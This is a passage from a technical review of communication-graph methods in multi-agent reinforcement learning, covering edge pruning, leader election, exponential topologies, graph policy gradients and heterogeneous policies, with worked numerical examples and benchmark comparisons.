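*Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced GA-Comm, which starts from the complete graph and removes edges before it computes the weights.

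1. For agent i, a recurrent network reads i's vector paired with each other agent's vector in turn, and outputs 1 (keep the edge) or 0 (cut it).
2. An attention formula divides the weight among the edges that remain.

Choosing between 0 and 1 normally blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores and replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation that backpropagation can handle. The order in which a recurrent network processes the agents can also affect which edges survive. They use a bidirectional network so that each decision depends on all the agents, which reduces the effect of order but does not restore exact permutation equivariance.

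GA-Comm was tested on traffic junctions where each car knew only its own position. It succeeded in 99.7% of cases with 5 cars, 97.6% with 10 and 82.3% with 20. CommNet's success rates were 93.5%, 78.8% and 6.5%. Those of IC3Net, in which each car learns only when to speak, were 93.2%, 90.8% and 70.9%. Cutting links, as GA-Comm does, helped most with 20 cars.

DICG's critic version reached 82.2% on its hard map without any messages at execution, close to GA-Comm's 82.3%. This doesn't show that the messages were unnecessary, because the two tests were probably not equally hard. DICG's cars could see one cell around them, and CommNet is listed at 50.2% on the hard map in the DICG paper but at 6.5% in the GA-Comm paper.

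MAGIC, introduced by Niu, Paleja and Gombolay in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (2021), extends the idea by choosing a new set of edges for each round. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, a sub-scheduler scores the possible links, samples which ones to keep, and passes the result to an attention layer. Another sub-scheduler can then pick different links for the next layer, so a robot might hear from a scout in one round and from the robot blocking its aisle in the next. Niu and colleagues report that MAGIC communicated 27.4% more efficiently than the methods they tested it against and achieved about 10.5% more reward in the hardest domain. They also ran it on physical robots.

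### Who builds the graph?

GA-Comm computes each link from both agents' vectors, so something has to hold both vectors before the link exists. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call this a proxy, an extra node that manages communication but takes no actions in the environment. Every agent sends its vector to the proxy, which builds the graph, runs the graph network and returns one result to each agent.

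Communicating through a proxy takes only 2n messages for n agents, or 2,000 for a thousand. However, every agent must be able to reach the proxy, all messages pass through it, and the proxy may have to score up to 999,000 possible links between those thousand agents. Cutting links at the proxy reduces the irrelevant information in each agent's result, but not the number of transmissions. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider a proxy realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones.

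Whether the proxy is needed after training depends on which network uses its output:

- DICG's critic version and GA-AC use the proxy only in training. GA-AC is Liu and colleagues' second method, which applies the same edge-cutting to a critic. Both then run with no communication at all.
- GA-Comm, MAGIC and DICG's policy version also need the proxy at execution.
- HetNet uses a proxy for its critic in training, but at execution its agents exchange messages directly with their neighbours.
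- DGN builds its graph from local exchange and needs no proxy at execution.

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that MAGE-X, a navigation method its designers present as distributed, still relies during execution on a supervising agent that assigns each robot its goal.

Agents can also learn which links to cut without a central node. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2025) presents BayesG, a method developed for traffic lights, where the road network fixes which junctions can communicate. Each junction learns a probability for each of its own links and samples which ones to use, so it can drop a physical link but never add one. Training rewards choices that improve traffic and penalises probabilities that stray from a preset value, which discourages junctions from settling on one pattern too early.

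Duan and colleagues tested BayesG on simulated road networks, the largest with 167 junctions laid out like part of Manhattan, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with. It used only local information during both training and execution. Because junctions do not move, these tests do not show whether the approach would work for robots whose possible links keep changing.

### Electing leaders

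A hierarchy can spread information across the whole team without a permanent central agent. *Learning Structured Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method, called LSC. At each time step, every agent uses its own observation to choose a weight of 0, 1 or 2 for its importance as a communicator. An agent becomes a leader if no agent within a set radius has a higher weight or is already a leader. If two leaders come within that radius of each other, the one with the lower weight steps down. A robot that has just found the beacon can therefore take over as leader of its part of the floor.

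The agents then communicate in three stages. Members send their vectors to their leader, the leaders exchange summaries with one another, and each leader sends the result back to its members. Suppose a thousand agents form 20 groups of 50, each group including its leader. The 980 members send one message each, the leaders send 20 × 19 = 380 to one another, and then they send 980 back to the members, for a total of 2,340.

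The election has no useful gradient, because a small change in an agent's weight usually leaves the leaders unchanged. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the choice of weight as an extra action and train it by Q-learning on the same reward as the main task. When they fixed all the weights at the same value, performance dropped significantly.

Their main test was a battle of 64 agents against 64 faster and stronger enemies. They kept the rest of the method the same and changed only the communication structure, then played 50 games with each version:

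| | Enemies killed | Agents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leaders | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| Nearby agents only | 62.4 | 43.6 |
| One central hub | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| No communication | 59.3 | 55.8 |

All four versions killed nearly all the enemies, so the structure mainly affected how many agents they lost. Agents with leaders learned to surround the enemy as a group, while in the other versions agents far from the fighting tended to wander off or retreat to the walls.

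The election never chooses two leaders within one radius of each other, so links between leaders must be longer than that radius. If the radius equals the robots' radio range, leaders can communicate only through robots in between, which adds delay and messages not included in the count of 2,340.

### Linking agents by number

*Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ExpoComm, a method that links agents in an exponential graph, without using the distance between them or learned importance. The agents are numbered around a ring, and each sends to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, up to the largest power of two below the team size. In the "one-peer" version, each agent sends only one message per time step and cycles through those offsets.

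An example with eight robots shows why this spreads news fast. Robot 0 finds the beacon and tells robot 1. At the second step, robots 0 and 1 send two places ahead and inform robots 2 and 3. At the third step, robots 0 to 3 send four places ahead and inform robots 4 to 7. The number of informed robots doubles at each step, so 1,024 robots need ten steps. If the same 1,024 robots stood in a 32 × 32 grid and each sent only to the four next to it, news would take 62 steps to travel between opposite corners.

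The structures compare as follows, with one message per link. The leader rows assume two groups of five and 20 groups of 50.

| Structure | Messages, 10 agents | Messages, 1,000 agents | Exchanges to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 90 | 999,000 | 1 |
| Central proxy | 20 | 2,000 | 1, up and back |
| Four nearest neighbours | 40 | 4,000 | Depends on the layout |
| Elected leaders | 18 | 2,340 | 1, in three stages |
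| Exponential, all distances | 40 | 10,000 | At most 4 and 10 |
| Exponential, one-peer | 10 | 1,000 | 4 and 10 |

Information that takes ten time steps to arrive is useful only if agents remember it along the way, so ExpoComm gives each agent a memory for messages. It also adds a training task in which a network must reconstruct the full state of the environment from a single agent's message. If the state isn't available, the task instead trains different agents to send similar messages at the same moment. Removing the memory or the extra task made the results worse.

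The tests covered twelve scenarios with 20 to 100 agents, in grid-world battles and chases and in planning the upkeep of infrastructure. One-peer ExpoComm was the best method in most of them. The most informative comparison is with random graphs that had the same number of links and the same memory and training task, so that only the pattern of links differed. On an upkeep task with 50 agents and correlated components, one-peer ExpoComm scored 43.8, random links 34.6 and no communication 24.8. With 100 agents, the scores were 19.2, −65.1 and −40.2 respectively, but the standard deviations over five runs ranged from 24 to 96. On the wind-farm task with 100 agents, random links scored 66.7, no communication 65.6 and the exponential graph 65.3. Part of ExpoComm's advantage over older methods therefore probably comes from the memory and the extra task.

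Li, Wang and colleagues found that learned links can take a lot of memory to train. They left out any run that needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory, which excluded CommFormer, a method that learns its graph, from the upkeep tests. CommFormer also learns one fixed set of links between particular agents, so it has no obvious way to add new agents, whereas an exponential graph can be rebuilt from the new team size alone.

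However, the ring numbers don't reflect where the robots are. Robots 0 and 512 may be at opposite ends of a site, and the design assumes that a message between them takes the same resources as one between adjacent robots. That is reasonable on a shared wireless network with full coverage, but with short-range radios the links might not exist.

### Learning groups that last

*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) learns who should talk to whom, but updates the overall structure only every K time steps, when it sorts agents into a few groups. This avoids choosing links from scratch at each step, which is a huge search because ten agents can form 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) different patterns of one-way links. Group membership is partial, so an agent can belong 90% to one group and 10% to another.

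The groups influence whom an agent is likely to contact. Suppose there are two groups. Robot 1's shares in them are 0.9 and 0.1, and robot 2's are 0.8 and 0.2, so their affinity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Robot 1's affinity with robot 3, whose shares are 0.1 and 0.9, is only 0.18. SCoUT adds the logarithm of the affinity to each possible recipient's score, so if the scores are otherwise equal, robot 1 is about four times as likely to contact robot 2 as robot 3. A high enough score for robot 3 can still outweigh this difference.

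At each step, an agent chooses an action, whether to send a message, and one recipient. A team of n agents therefore sends at most n messages per step, as in one-peer ExpoComm, and each message arrives one step later. To judge whether a message was worth sending, the critic predicts the recipient's future reward with all the messages the recipient received, then again with that message removed. The difference is the message's credit. Without this credit, useful messages become harder to identify as the team grows, because one message among hundreds barely changes the shared reward.

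The grouping network and the critic are used only in training, after which each agent runs its own policy. Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT with hundreds of agents and found that it stayed effective while earlier learned-communication methods got worse with scale. They used about 1.6 times as many agents as earlier work in Battle, a grid-world fight, and 12 times as many in Pursuit, a chase. Removing the lasting groups and the message credit separately in Pursuit showed that both were critical. Like ExpoComm, SCoUT lets an agent message any teammate, so robots that can communicate only over short distances would need a further restriction.

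### Should the graph change as agents move?

SCoUT's lasting groups are one answer to a dispute that goes back to 2019. Khan and colleagues linked each robot to its three or four nearest neighbours at the start and kept those links. Their larger teams learned the task only with these fixed links. They argue that the policy otherwise has to learn to act on every graph that might arise, and the number of possible graphs grows rapidly with team size. Three robots can form 8 graphs with two-way links, while ten can form 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion. Robots moving on a plane will form only some of these, but the number still grows quickly.

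Nayak and colleagues rebuild InforMARL's graph at every time step, and InforMARL still learned navigation from less experience and performed better than the methods they compared it with. They argue that frozen links suited Khan and colleagues' formation-flying task because robots in formation keep roughly the same neighbours. In navigation, each robot heads for its own goal and passes different teammates on the way, so a frozen graph would soon connect it to distant robots and leave out the one it is about to hit.

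This explanation accounts convincingly for the difference between tasks, but not for why changing graphs failed outright in Khan and colleagues' larger teams. The methods differ in other ways that could matter. InforMARL gives the network the distance along each edge, uses attention weights, and builds on a multi-agent version of PPO, while Khan and colleagues used a plain policy gradient with fixed link weights.

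Jiang and colleagues let DGN's graph change as agents move, but they hold it fixed across two successive time steps when computing the training error, because their network struggled to converge when the graph changed quickly. They also penalize sharp shifts in an agent's attention weights from one step to the next. One-peer ExpoComm changes every link at every step and still trained well with 100 agents. Its links follow a fixed cycle, whereas the links in formation flying depended on where the robots moved as they explored. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from unpredictable changes than from change itself.

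## How are policy gradients trained through a communication graph?

When agents exchange messages, an agent's action also depends on what its neighbours observed and how their networks encoded it, so training has to adjust the senders as well as the receiver. Graph Policy Gradients (GPG; Khan et al., 2019) does this using only the team's reward, without a critic. GPPO (2023) gives each agent a critic that uses its neighbours' messages. InforMARL (2023) trains with a critic that receives an average over the whole team.

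### One reward for the whole team

Khan and colleagues tested GPG on formation flying, in which identical robots must each reach an assigned goal without colliding. A robot's only input is its position relative to its goal. Graph-convolution layers combine these inputs across linked robots and output a distribution over moves for each robot. At each step the team receives one shared reward. If any robots collide, the reward is a fixed penalty, −β. Otherwise it is minus the sum of the robots' distances to their goals.

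Three robots that are 6, 4 and 5 metres from their goals receive a reward of −15, the negative sum of their distances. The collision penalty β must be larger than the typical sum, which grows with the size of the team, or a collision would raise the reward.

Training repeats this loop:

1. Place the robots, link each to its nearest neighbours and keep those links for the episode.
2. At each step, run the graph convolution, sample a move for every robot, carry out the moves and record the reward.
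3. At the end of the episode, add up the rewards.
4. Compute the gradient and update the weights.

The gradient is

∇J = E[ ( Σₜ ∇ log( π₁(a₁ₜ | x₁ₜ, G) · … · π_N(a_Nₜ | x_Nₜ, G) ) ) · ( Σₜ rₜ ) ]

where xₙₜ is robot n's input at step t, aₙₜ is its move, and G is the graph through which its neighbours' inputs reach it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the first bracket splits into one term per robot and time step. The second bracket is a single number, the episode's total reward, and it multiplies every term.

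This makes the signal noisy. Suppose the first two robots each move a metre closer to their goals and the third moves a metre away. The summed distance falls from 15 to 14, and the update treats the third robot's mistake as favourably as the other two moves. Only averaging over many episodes separates the good moves from the bad one. The total also includes rewards received before each move, which that move could not have affected.

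Khan and colleagues trained GPG with 3, 5 and 10 robots, repeating each experiment three times. They compared it with a plain policy gradient and PPO, both using fully connected networks, and with a recurrent version of PPO. GPG converged at all three team sizes. The plain policy gradient learned nothing meaningful, and both versions of PPO learned only part of the task.

The comparison with the plain policy gradient is the most informative because the two methods used the same learning settings and differed in the network. GPG's graph network had fewer hidden units per layer, 16 against 64, so greater size does not explain its better results. In this task, the choice of network mattered more than PPO's better update rule. Khan and colleagues did not train a graph network with PPO.

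GPG still needed more samples as the team grew. Training ten robots took more than nine hours on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics processor, so Khan and colleagues looked for ways to train on a few robots and run the trained policy on many. They also trained small teams in AirSim, a drone simulator that runs in real time and so produced about a tenth as much data in the same period. GPG learned there too, while the baselines had not learned reasonable behaviour after 50,000 episodes.

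### A critic that uses the same messages

GPPO starts from independent PPO, in which each agent has a policy and a critic that receive only its own observation. Bettini and colleagues chose it because it needs no global information, and because it had already beaten many methods with fully informed critics on standard benchmarks. Its weakness is that the critic has no information about teammates, which leaves it exposed to non-stationarity. GPPO reduces the problem by placing one message-passing layer in front of both the policy and the critic:

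hᵢ = ψ(zᵢ) + Σ φ(zⱼ ‖ eᵢⱼ), summing over all j in N(i)

As before, zᵢ is robot i's encoded observation and eᵢⱼ contains its position and velocity relative to robot j. Each receiving robot runs the network φ, so a sender can broadcast one vector along with its position and velocity, and each receiver computes a different message from them.

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe GPPO as using raw observations as the messages and joining the robot's own observation to hᵢ before the decoders. In their own account, Bettini and colleagues instead use a learned encoder and pass only hᵢ to the decoders.

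PPO's ratio now compares π(aᵢ | o(Nᵢ); θ) with π(aᵢ | o(Nᵢ); θ₀), where o(Nᵢ) is the set of observations in the neighbourhood. New weights change the messages and how robots respond to them, and the ratio captures both effects. The clip therefore limits the incentive to shift a robot's behaviour even when the shift comes from a neighbour's encoder. But the clip acts on each robot separately, so if ten robots each make their sampled action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely.

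The policy and the critic share the encoder and the message layer, so both the advantage and the critic's prediction error train those layers. Jiang (2026), in *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation*, tested this kind of sharing on simulated drones that had to serve 120 ground users while staying linked to one another. PPO with a shared base did better than PPO with separate networks, and adding a graph layer made the drones cooperate more. This supports GPPO's design, though only on one task.

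### How a receiver's gradient reaches the sender

In a small example, each message is a single number. Robot 1 senses the beacon, so its observation is 1. Its encoder multiplies this by a weight w = 0.5 and sends the result, 0.5, to robot 2. Robot 2 multiplies the message by its own weight u = 2, which gives 1, and the logistic function turns that into a 0.73 probability of moving towards robot 1. Robot 2 makes the move, and the advantage is +2.

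The quantity to increase is 2 · log 0.73. Backpropagation works from the end of the calculation to the start:

- The derivative with respect to robot 2's score, the number that went into the logistic function, is 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54.
- For robot 2's weight u, multiply by the message: 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27.
- For the message, multiply by u instead: 0.54 × 2 = 1.08.
- For robot 1's weight w, multiply that by robot 1's observation: 1.08 × 1 = 1.08.

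The derivative for the message travels back along the edge. Robot 1 can improve its encoder from this number alone, without a record of robot 2's action or the reward that followed. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.61 and u to 2.03, and the probability of the same move rises from 0.73 to 0.77.

This also shows how a differentiable channel avoids the deadlock in which messages are useless until receivers respond to them. If u were 0, robot 2 would ignore the message and robot 1's gradient would be 0. But the gradient for u would be 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so robot 2 would start to use the message, and robot 1's gradient would be nonzero from the next update.

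With vectors in place of single numbers, the gradient for the weights ω of GPPO's encoder is

∂L/∂ω = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂hᵢ · [ ∂ψ/∂zᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂ω + Σⱼ ∂φ/∂zⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂ω ]

where Lᵢ is robot i's objective, including its critic's error. The first term in the brackets comes from the robot's own observation and the second from its neighbours'. A robot with six neighbours therefore contributes seven terms. With more rounds, the gradient travels back along as many edges as the information travelled forward.

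Foerster and colleagues explain why a gradient from the receiver gives the sender more information than trial and error. If an agent picks its message as an action, the Q-learning error applies only to that message. The gradient has one entry for every number in the message, which gives the direction in which that number should change. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise feeds messages to both policies and critics, so the gradients of both reach the senders.

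### What the backward step requires

When the agents are simulated on one computer, their networks form one large calculation, and standard software can run the backward step through all of it. PPO makes several passes over each batch and recomputes the messages with the new weights each time, so the stored record of an agent's step has to include its neighbours' observations and the links that existed at that moment.

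The backward step would be much harder on separate robots. A robot that broadcasts 64 numbers to six neighbours sends them once, but each neighbour would return a different gradient, 384 numbers in all. Every further pass over the batch would need another exchange in both directions. The robots also can't compute the advantage until they have seen what followed the action, and by then some may have moved out of range.

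Foerster and colleagues avoided this by assuming centralised learning, with no limits on communication until deployment. Bettini and colleagues treat sending gradients back as ordinary communication between neighbours, so in their view a team whose robots each have their own weights can train wherever its members can exchange messages. GPPO, however, shares one set of weights across the team, and they say this makes its training centralised unless a distributed method keeps the copies in agreement.

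Digital radios add another obstacle, because rounding a number before sending it blocks the gradient. Differentiable discrete communication learning, which *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) builds on, avoids this problem. The sender adds random noise to its number, rounds the result to an integer and sends the integer. The receiver decodes it into the original number plus noise that does not depend on the original number. The derivative of the decoded number with respect to the original is then exactly 1, so the gradient passes from the receiver to the sender unchanged.

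### Obstacles and goals as nodes

GPG and GPPO put only robots in the graph, while InforMARL also includes the objects around them. Nayak and colleagues tested InforMARL mainly on a task called Target, in which each agent must reach its own goal among obstacles. At every step, an agent's reward is the negative of its distance to the goal, plus 5 if it has reached the goal and minus 5 if it collides. The team shares the sum of these rewards.

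An agent's step runs as follows.

1. The agent builds a node for each agent, obstacle and goal within its sensing radius. The node holds the object's position and velocity relative to the agent, the relative position of the object's own goal, and a code for the type of object. Obstacles and goals have no goal of their own, so their own position fills that slot.
2. Two attention layers update the nodes. Each computes xᵢ′ = W₁xᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ W₂xⱼ, where the W's are learned matrices, and the distance between two objects helps determine the attention weight αᵢⱼ.
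3. The agent joins the resulting vector to its own observation, which holds its position, its velocity and the relative position of its goal.
4. The policy chooses an acceleration from the joined vector.

During training, the method also averages the final vectors of all N agents, X = (1/N) Σ xᵢ, and passes X to a critic. The rest is standard multi-agent PPO with previously published settings.

With three agents, all of them reached their goals in all 100 test episodes. A recurrent multi-agent PPO that knew the positions of all objects did so in 96% of episodes. Nayak and colleagues also reran GPG, which succeeded in 7% of episodes with fixed links and 8% with changing ones. They attribute its failure to the missing obstacle nodes, since a robot can't steer around an obstacle that isn't in its input. That is surely part of the explanation, but GPG's training method also differs, and the comparison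 doesn't separate the causes.

Agents with a sensing radius of 0.5 metres earned more reward than agents with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, but raising the radius further, up to 5 metres, added little reward. Nayak and colleagues reason that distant agents have little influence on an agent's immediate decisions.

### Why a padded list learned worse than global state

Before testing the graph, Nayak and colleagues checked whether a simple list of nearby objects would do. They trained recurrent multi-agent PPO, without a graph, on Target with three agents and three obstacles, and varied what each agent received:

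- Local: its own position and velocity, and the relative position of its goal.
- Global: the same, plus the relative positions of all other agents and obstacles.
- Neighbourhood: the local information, plus the relative positions of objects within a set distance, in a list with one, three or five slots. Zeros filled the empty slots.

The global version learned best. The version with the five-slot list earned much less reward, even though each agent shares the scene with exactly five other objects (two agents and three obstacles), so the list holds the same information as the global input whenever all five are in range.

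Nayak and colleagues blame the inconsistency of the list over time. An object's position appears while it is in range and is replaced by zeros when it moves out. Zeros are also a poor marker for absence, because a relative position of (0, 0) describes an object directly on top of the agent. An obstacle that drifts out of range could therefore look to the network like one that has suddenly arrived.

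The list contained less information whenever something was out of range, so the test does not isolate the effect of the padding. But InforMARL's agents also sensed only their surroundings, and they learned at least as well as the agents with global information. Their messages can carry information from beyond an agent's own range, which gives them some advantage over agents using the list. The graph also handles missing objects more cleanly, because when an object leaves, its term drops out of the sum and the remaining attention weights rescale to add up to 1.

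### What the critic has to receive

In standard multi-agent PPO, the critic receives either the true state or the concatenated observations of all agents, so its input grows with the number of agents.

*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) keeps the input size fixed by giving the critic the observations and actions of only the K agents closest to the agent it evaluates. The designer has to choose K. The argument for the method is that nearby agents are the relevant ones, which is also the assumption behind distance-based links.

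| Critic | Used in | Information needed for training | Does its input grow with the team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPG | Team reward | No critic |
| Own observation | Independent PPO | One agent's observations and reward | No |
| Neighbourhood | GPPO | Messages from neighbours | No |
| K nearest agents | Neighbourhood-based actor-critic | Observations and actions of K agents | No, K sets it |
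| Pooled graph | InforMARL | Vectors from every agent | No |
| Full state | Multi-agent PPO | Everything, from every agent | Yes |

InforMARL's critic has a fixed input size, so it has the same number of weights for three agents as for a hundred. It is still not local, because computing the average requires collecting every agent's vector at each step. GPPO's critic uses only the information that neighbours already send.

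Nayak and colleagues compared their pooled critic with one that concatenated the agents' information. With three agents, the two critics learned equally fast and equally well, and the pooled critic had far fewer weights. They did not repeat the comparison with a large team, where the difference in the number of weights would be greatest.

A drawback of averaging is that it discards the number of agents, which affects the team's reward. InforMARL's team reward was about 205 with three agents and 429 with ten, so a critic trained on three agents would probably predict badly for ten. This doesn't matter when a finished policy runs on a larger team, because the critic is no longer used, but it could matter if training continues with the larger team.

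*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pooled critic for agents that act at different times, such as satellites. Two agents share an edge only if they are in range and act at the same step. The method, AsynCoMARL, had success and collision rates similar to those of leading methods, with 26% fewer messages passed between agents.

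### Training without a central computer

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, remove central information from training altogether. In their method, DG-MAPPO, each agent has its own policy, critic and attention network. Agents exchange vectors over several rounds, and each one joins the result to its own observation. The agent's policy and critic both use this joined vector, and PPO updates them from the agent's own stored experience. The agents need a common reward, which they can compute by repeatedly averaging their individual rewards with their neighbours'.

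DG-MAPPO handles the sender's learning differently from GPPO. Shaik and colleagues list what agents transmit during training: vectors, network weights and, if necessary, rewards. Gradients are not on the list. Instead, each agent updates its attention network locally, then replaces those weights with the average of its own and its neighbours':

ψᵢ ← (1/|Nᵢ|) Σ ψⱼ, summing over all j in N(i), including i itself

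After its local update, each agent averages its weights with its neighbours' weights. If an agent's weight is 1 and its two neighbours' are 2 and 3, it continues with 2. This spreads what a receiver has learned about using messages to the senders. An additional training term penalises differences between neighbours' final vectors. It helped a good deal when agents exchanged messages six times per step, but only slightly when they exchanged them once.

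DG-MAPPO matched or beat the best of three centrally trained methods in nine of ten battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a video-game benchmark. In a battle with ten units of mixed types, it won 98.9% of games, against 81.8% for multi-agent PPO. In the largest battle, with 25 identical units, it won 95.3% against 100%. The comparison favours DG-MAPPO in one respect, because its agents communicate during the battle and the other methods' agents do not. It therefore shows that a team can do without a central critic if its members can communicate, but not that local critics are better. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' scores on this benchmark from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods.

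The DG-MAPPO paper presents its method as apparently the first to remove centralised information entirely. But Bettini and colleagues had already designed critics that need only neighbours' messages, and suggested distributed optimisation as a way to keep GPPO's weights in agreement. DG-MAPPO's contribution is to put this kind of optimisation into practice, using averaging, and test it on hard benchmarks.

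Whether this saves communication depends on radio range. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that a central learner needs less communication when every robot can reach it directly. It becomes less efficient when messages have to pass from robot to robot. If ten robots stand in a line with the learner at one end, collecting one record from each of the other nine takes 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 transmissions, and with a hundred robots it takes 4,950. One round of messages between neighbours takes 18 transmissions in the line of ten and 198 in the line of a hundred. However, agents must also send their attention weights to their neighbours at every update, and a single attention layer has about 33,000 weights when the vectors have 128 numbers.

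A few rounds of communication per step were enough in practice. Shaik and colleagues cut the communication range from 9 units to 4 and replayed a hard battle with six agents. The team won 77% of games with one round per step and 84% with either three or six.

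## Can agents that share one network still behave differently?

GPG and GPPO give every robot the same weights, so two robots with the same input get the same output. This is harmless when all the robots have the same job, but it is a problem when one should wait while another passes through a door, or when a heavy robot should act differently from a light one.

### Kinds of difference

Bettini and colleagues sort teams by how their members differ. Robots differ physically if their hardware does, for example in sensors, motors or top speed. They differ behaviourally if two of them can respond differently to the same input. Robots that behave differently may still pursue the same objective, which in reinforcement learning means the same reward function, or they may pursue different ones. This gives five kinds of mixed team:

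- Different bodies, same behaviour: robots with different sensors convert their scans to a common form and build one map.
- Different bodies and behaviour, same objective: robots with different top speeds divide up an area they must cover together.
- Different bodies, behaviour and objectives: groups of unlike robots map a disaster area, and each group has its own part of the job to optimise.
- Same bodies, different behaviour, same objective: one of two identical drones surveys a site from far away and directs the other to places that need a closer look.
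- Same bodies, different behaviour and objectives: one of several identical rescue robots earns reward for clearing debris and the others for searching.

*Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) extends HetNet to larger teams. HetNet gives each class of agent its own weights. This scheme does not measure how much team members differ, and it leaves out differences that develop during a mission, such as a draining battery.

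### What a shared network needs

A small game shows the limit of sharing. Two agents each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the choices differ and 0.5 if they match. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, prove that a shared policy with no clue about which agent is which can't earn more than 0.75. Such a policy gives both agents the same probability α of choosing A, so their choices match with probability α² + (1 − α)². The expected reward is

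1 − ½ (α² + (1 − α)²) = 0.75 − (α − 0.5)²

The best choice is α = 0.5, which amounts to both agents tossing a coin. Two separate policies can earn 1 every time, because one can always choose A and the other always B.

To give agents different roles, a shared network needs an input that differs between them. Bettini and colleagues call this behavioural typing. In explicit typing, the designer adds a constant to each agent's input, usually the agent's index. In inferred typing, the role depends on the observations alone. For example, if two robots carry a package, the network can treat the one further from the goal as the rear carrier.

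### Two robots of different mass

Bettini and colleagues tested inferred typing with two robots on a line, one heavier than the other. Each robot observes its own position and velocity, shares them with the other, and chooses a force. The team's reward rises with the speed of its fastest member and falls with the energy it uses. The best plan is for the heavy robot to stay still while the light one moves at top speed.

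They trained GPPO and HetGPPO, which is the same model with separate weights for each robot. HetGPPO learned the best plan directly, with forces that don't depend on the observations at all. GPPO can't represent that plan. Its shared weights make it permutation equivariant, so swapping the robots' velocities must swap their forces:

f₁(v₁, v₂) = f₂(v₂, v₁)

When both robots are at rest, v₁ = v₂, so f₁ = f₂ and they push equally hard. But the same force accelerates the lighter robot more. If the robots weigh 2 kg and 1 kg and each pushes with 1 newton for a tenth of a second, they reach 0.05 and 0.1 metres per second, ignoring friction. Because their velocities now differ, the network can apply a rule in which the faster robot keeps accelerating and the slower one stops. GPPO learned such a rule, and without noise it performed as well as HetGPPO.

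The rule depends on which velocity reading is larger, so noise can flip the roles. Bettini and colleagues added random errors of up to ±0.3 to the observations. In the example above, the light robot leads by only 0.05, so two independent errors of that size would reverse the order of the readings about 42% of the time. The chance drops to about 1% with a lead of 0.5, and a reversal is impossible above 0.6. In their runs, the noise occasionally made the shared policy move the heavy robot but did not affect HetGPPO.

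### Two identical robots in a corridor

In the other test, two identical robots start at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one. Each has to reach a goal behind the other. To let the other pass, one robot must pull into one of two robot-sized recesses in the middle of the corridor. The robots observe and share their positions and velocities.

These robots are physically identical, so the shared network has to use their relative positions and velocities to determine which one gives way. It took about 300 training iterations to learn this, compared with 20 for HetGPPO. At 200 episodes per iteration, that is about 60,000 episodes compared with 4,000.

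Bettini and colleagues then ran both tasks at 50 levels of observation noise, from 0 to 2, with 100 runs per level. All the policies earned full reward without noise. As noise rose, the shared network's reward fell quickly in the two-mass task and almost immediately in the corridor. HetGPPO tolerated more noise, and it still completed the corridor task about 20% of the time at high levels.

Two wheeled robots also ran the corridor task, ten times with each model. In simulation, every run had finished within 15 seconds. On the real robots, HetGPPO did as well as in simulation, but the shared network finished only 5 of 10 runs within the 60-second limit. The corridor is symmetric, so the shared network couldn't tell the robots apart by position alone and relied on whether each was moving towards the centre or away from it. Delays and measurement errors made the real velocity estimates unreliable,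 so the robots kept swapping roles near the recesses, each giving way in turn.

These results show that inferred typing is fragile, but they don't show whether sharing a network is itself the problem. GPPO had no agent index in its input and no memory, so it assigned the roles again at every step. An index would have given it a fixed rule for which agent gives way, and a memory might have let it keep to a decision.

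Inferred typing also needs a difference that the robots can observe. In another task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to pass through a large gap and a small one. Their sizes did not affect their observations, and with a shared network they never got through.

### Why an index is often not enough

Giving each agent an index makes its input unique, so a large enough shared network could in principle give each agent any policy. Tessera and colleagues tested how well this works in two games with up to 16 agents. In one, an agent earns 1 if nobody else chose its action and 1/k if k agents, including itself, chose it. In the other, agents earn 1 only if they all choose the same action. Each game lasts ten steps, and the agents observe everyone's previous choices.

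| Agents | Different actions: separate networks | Different actions: shared | Different actions: shared with index | Same action: separate networks | Same action: shared | Same action: shared with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

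When the agents should choose different actions, the shared network without an agent index earned a reward of about 1/n with n agents, the same as if they all chose the same action. Adding the index helped, but even with two agents the reward was below the 0.75 they would average by choosing at random. When the agents should choose the same action, separate networks did badly.

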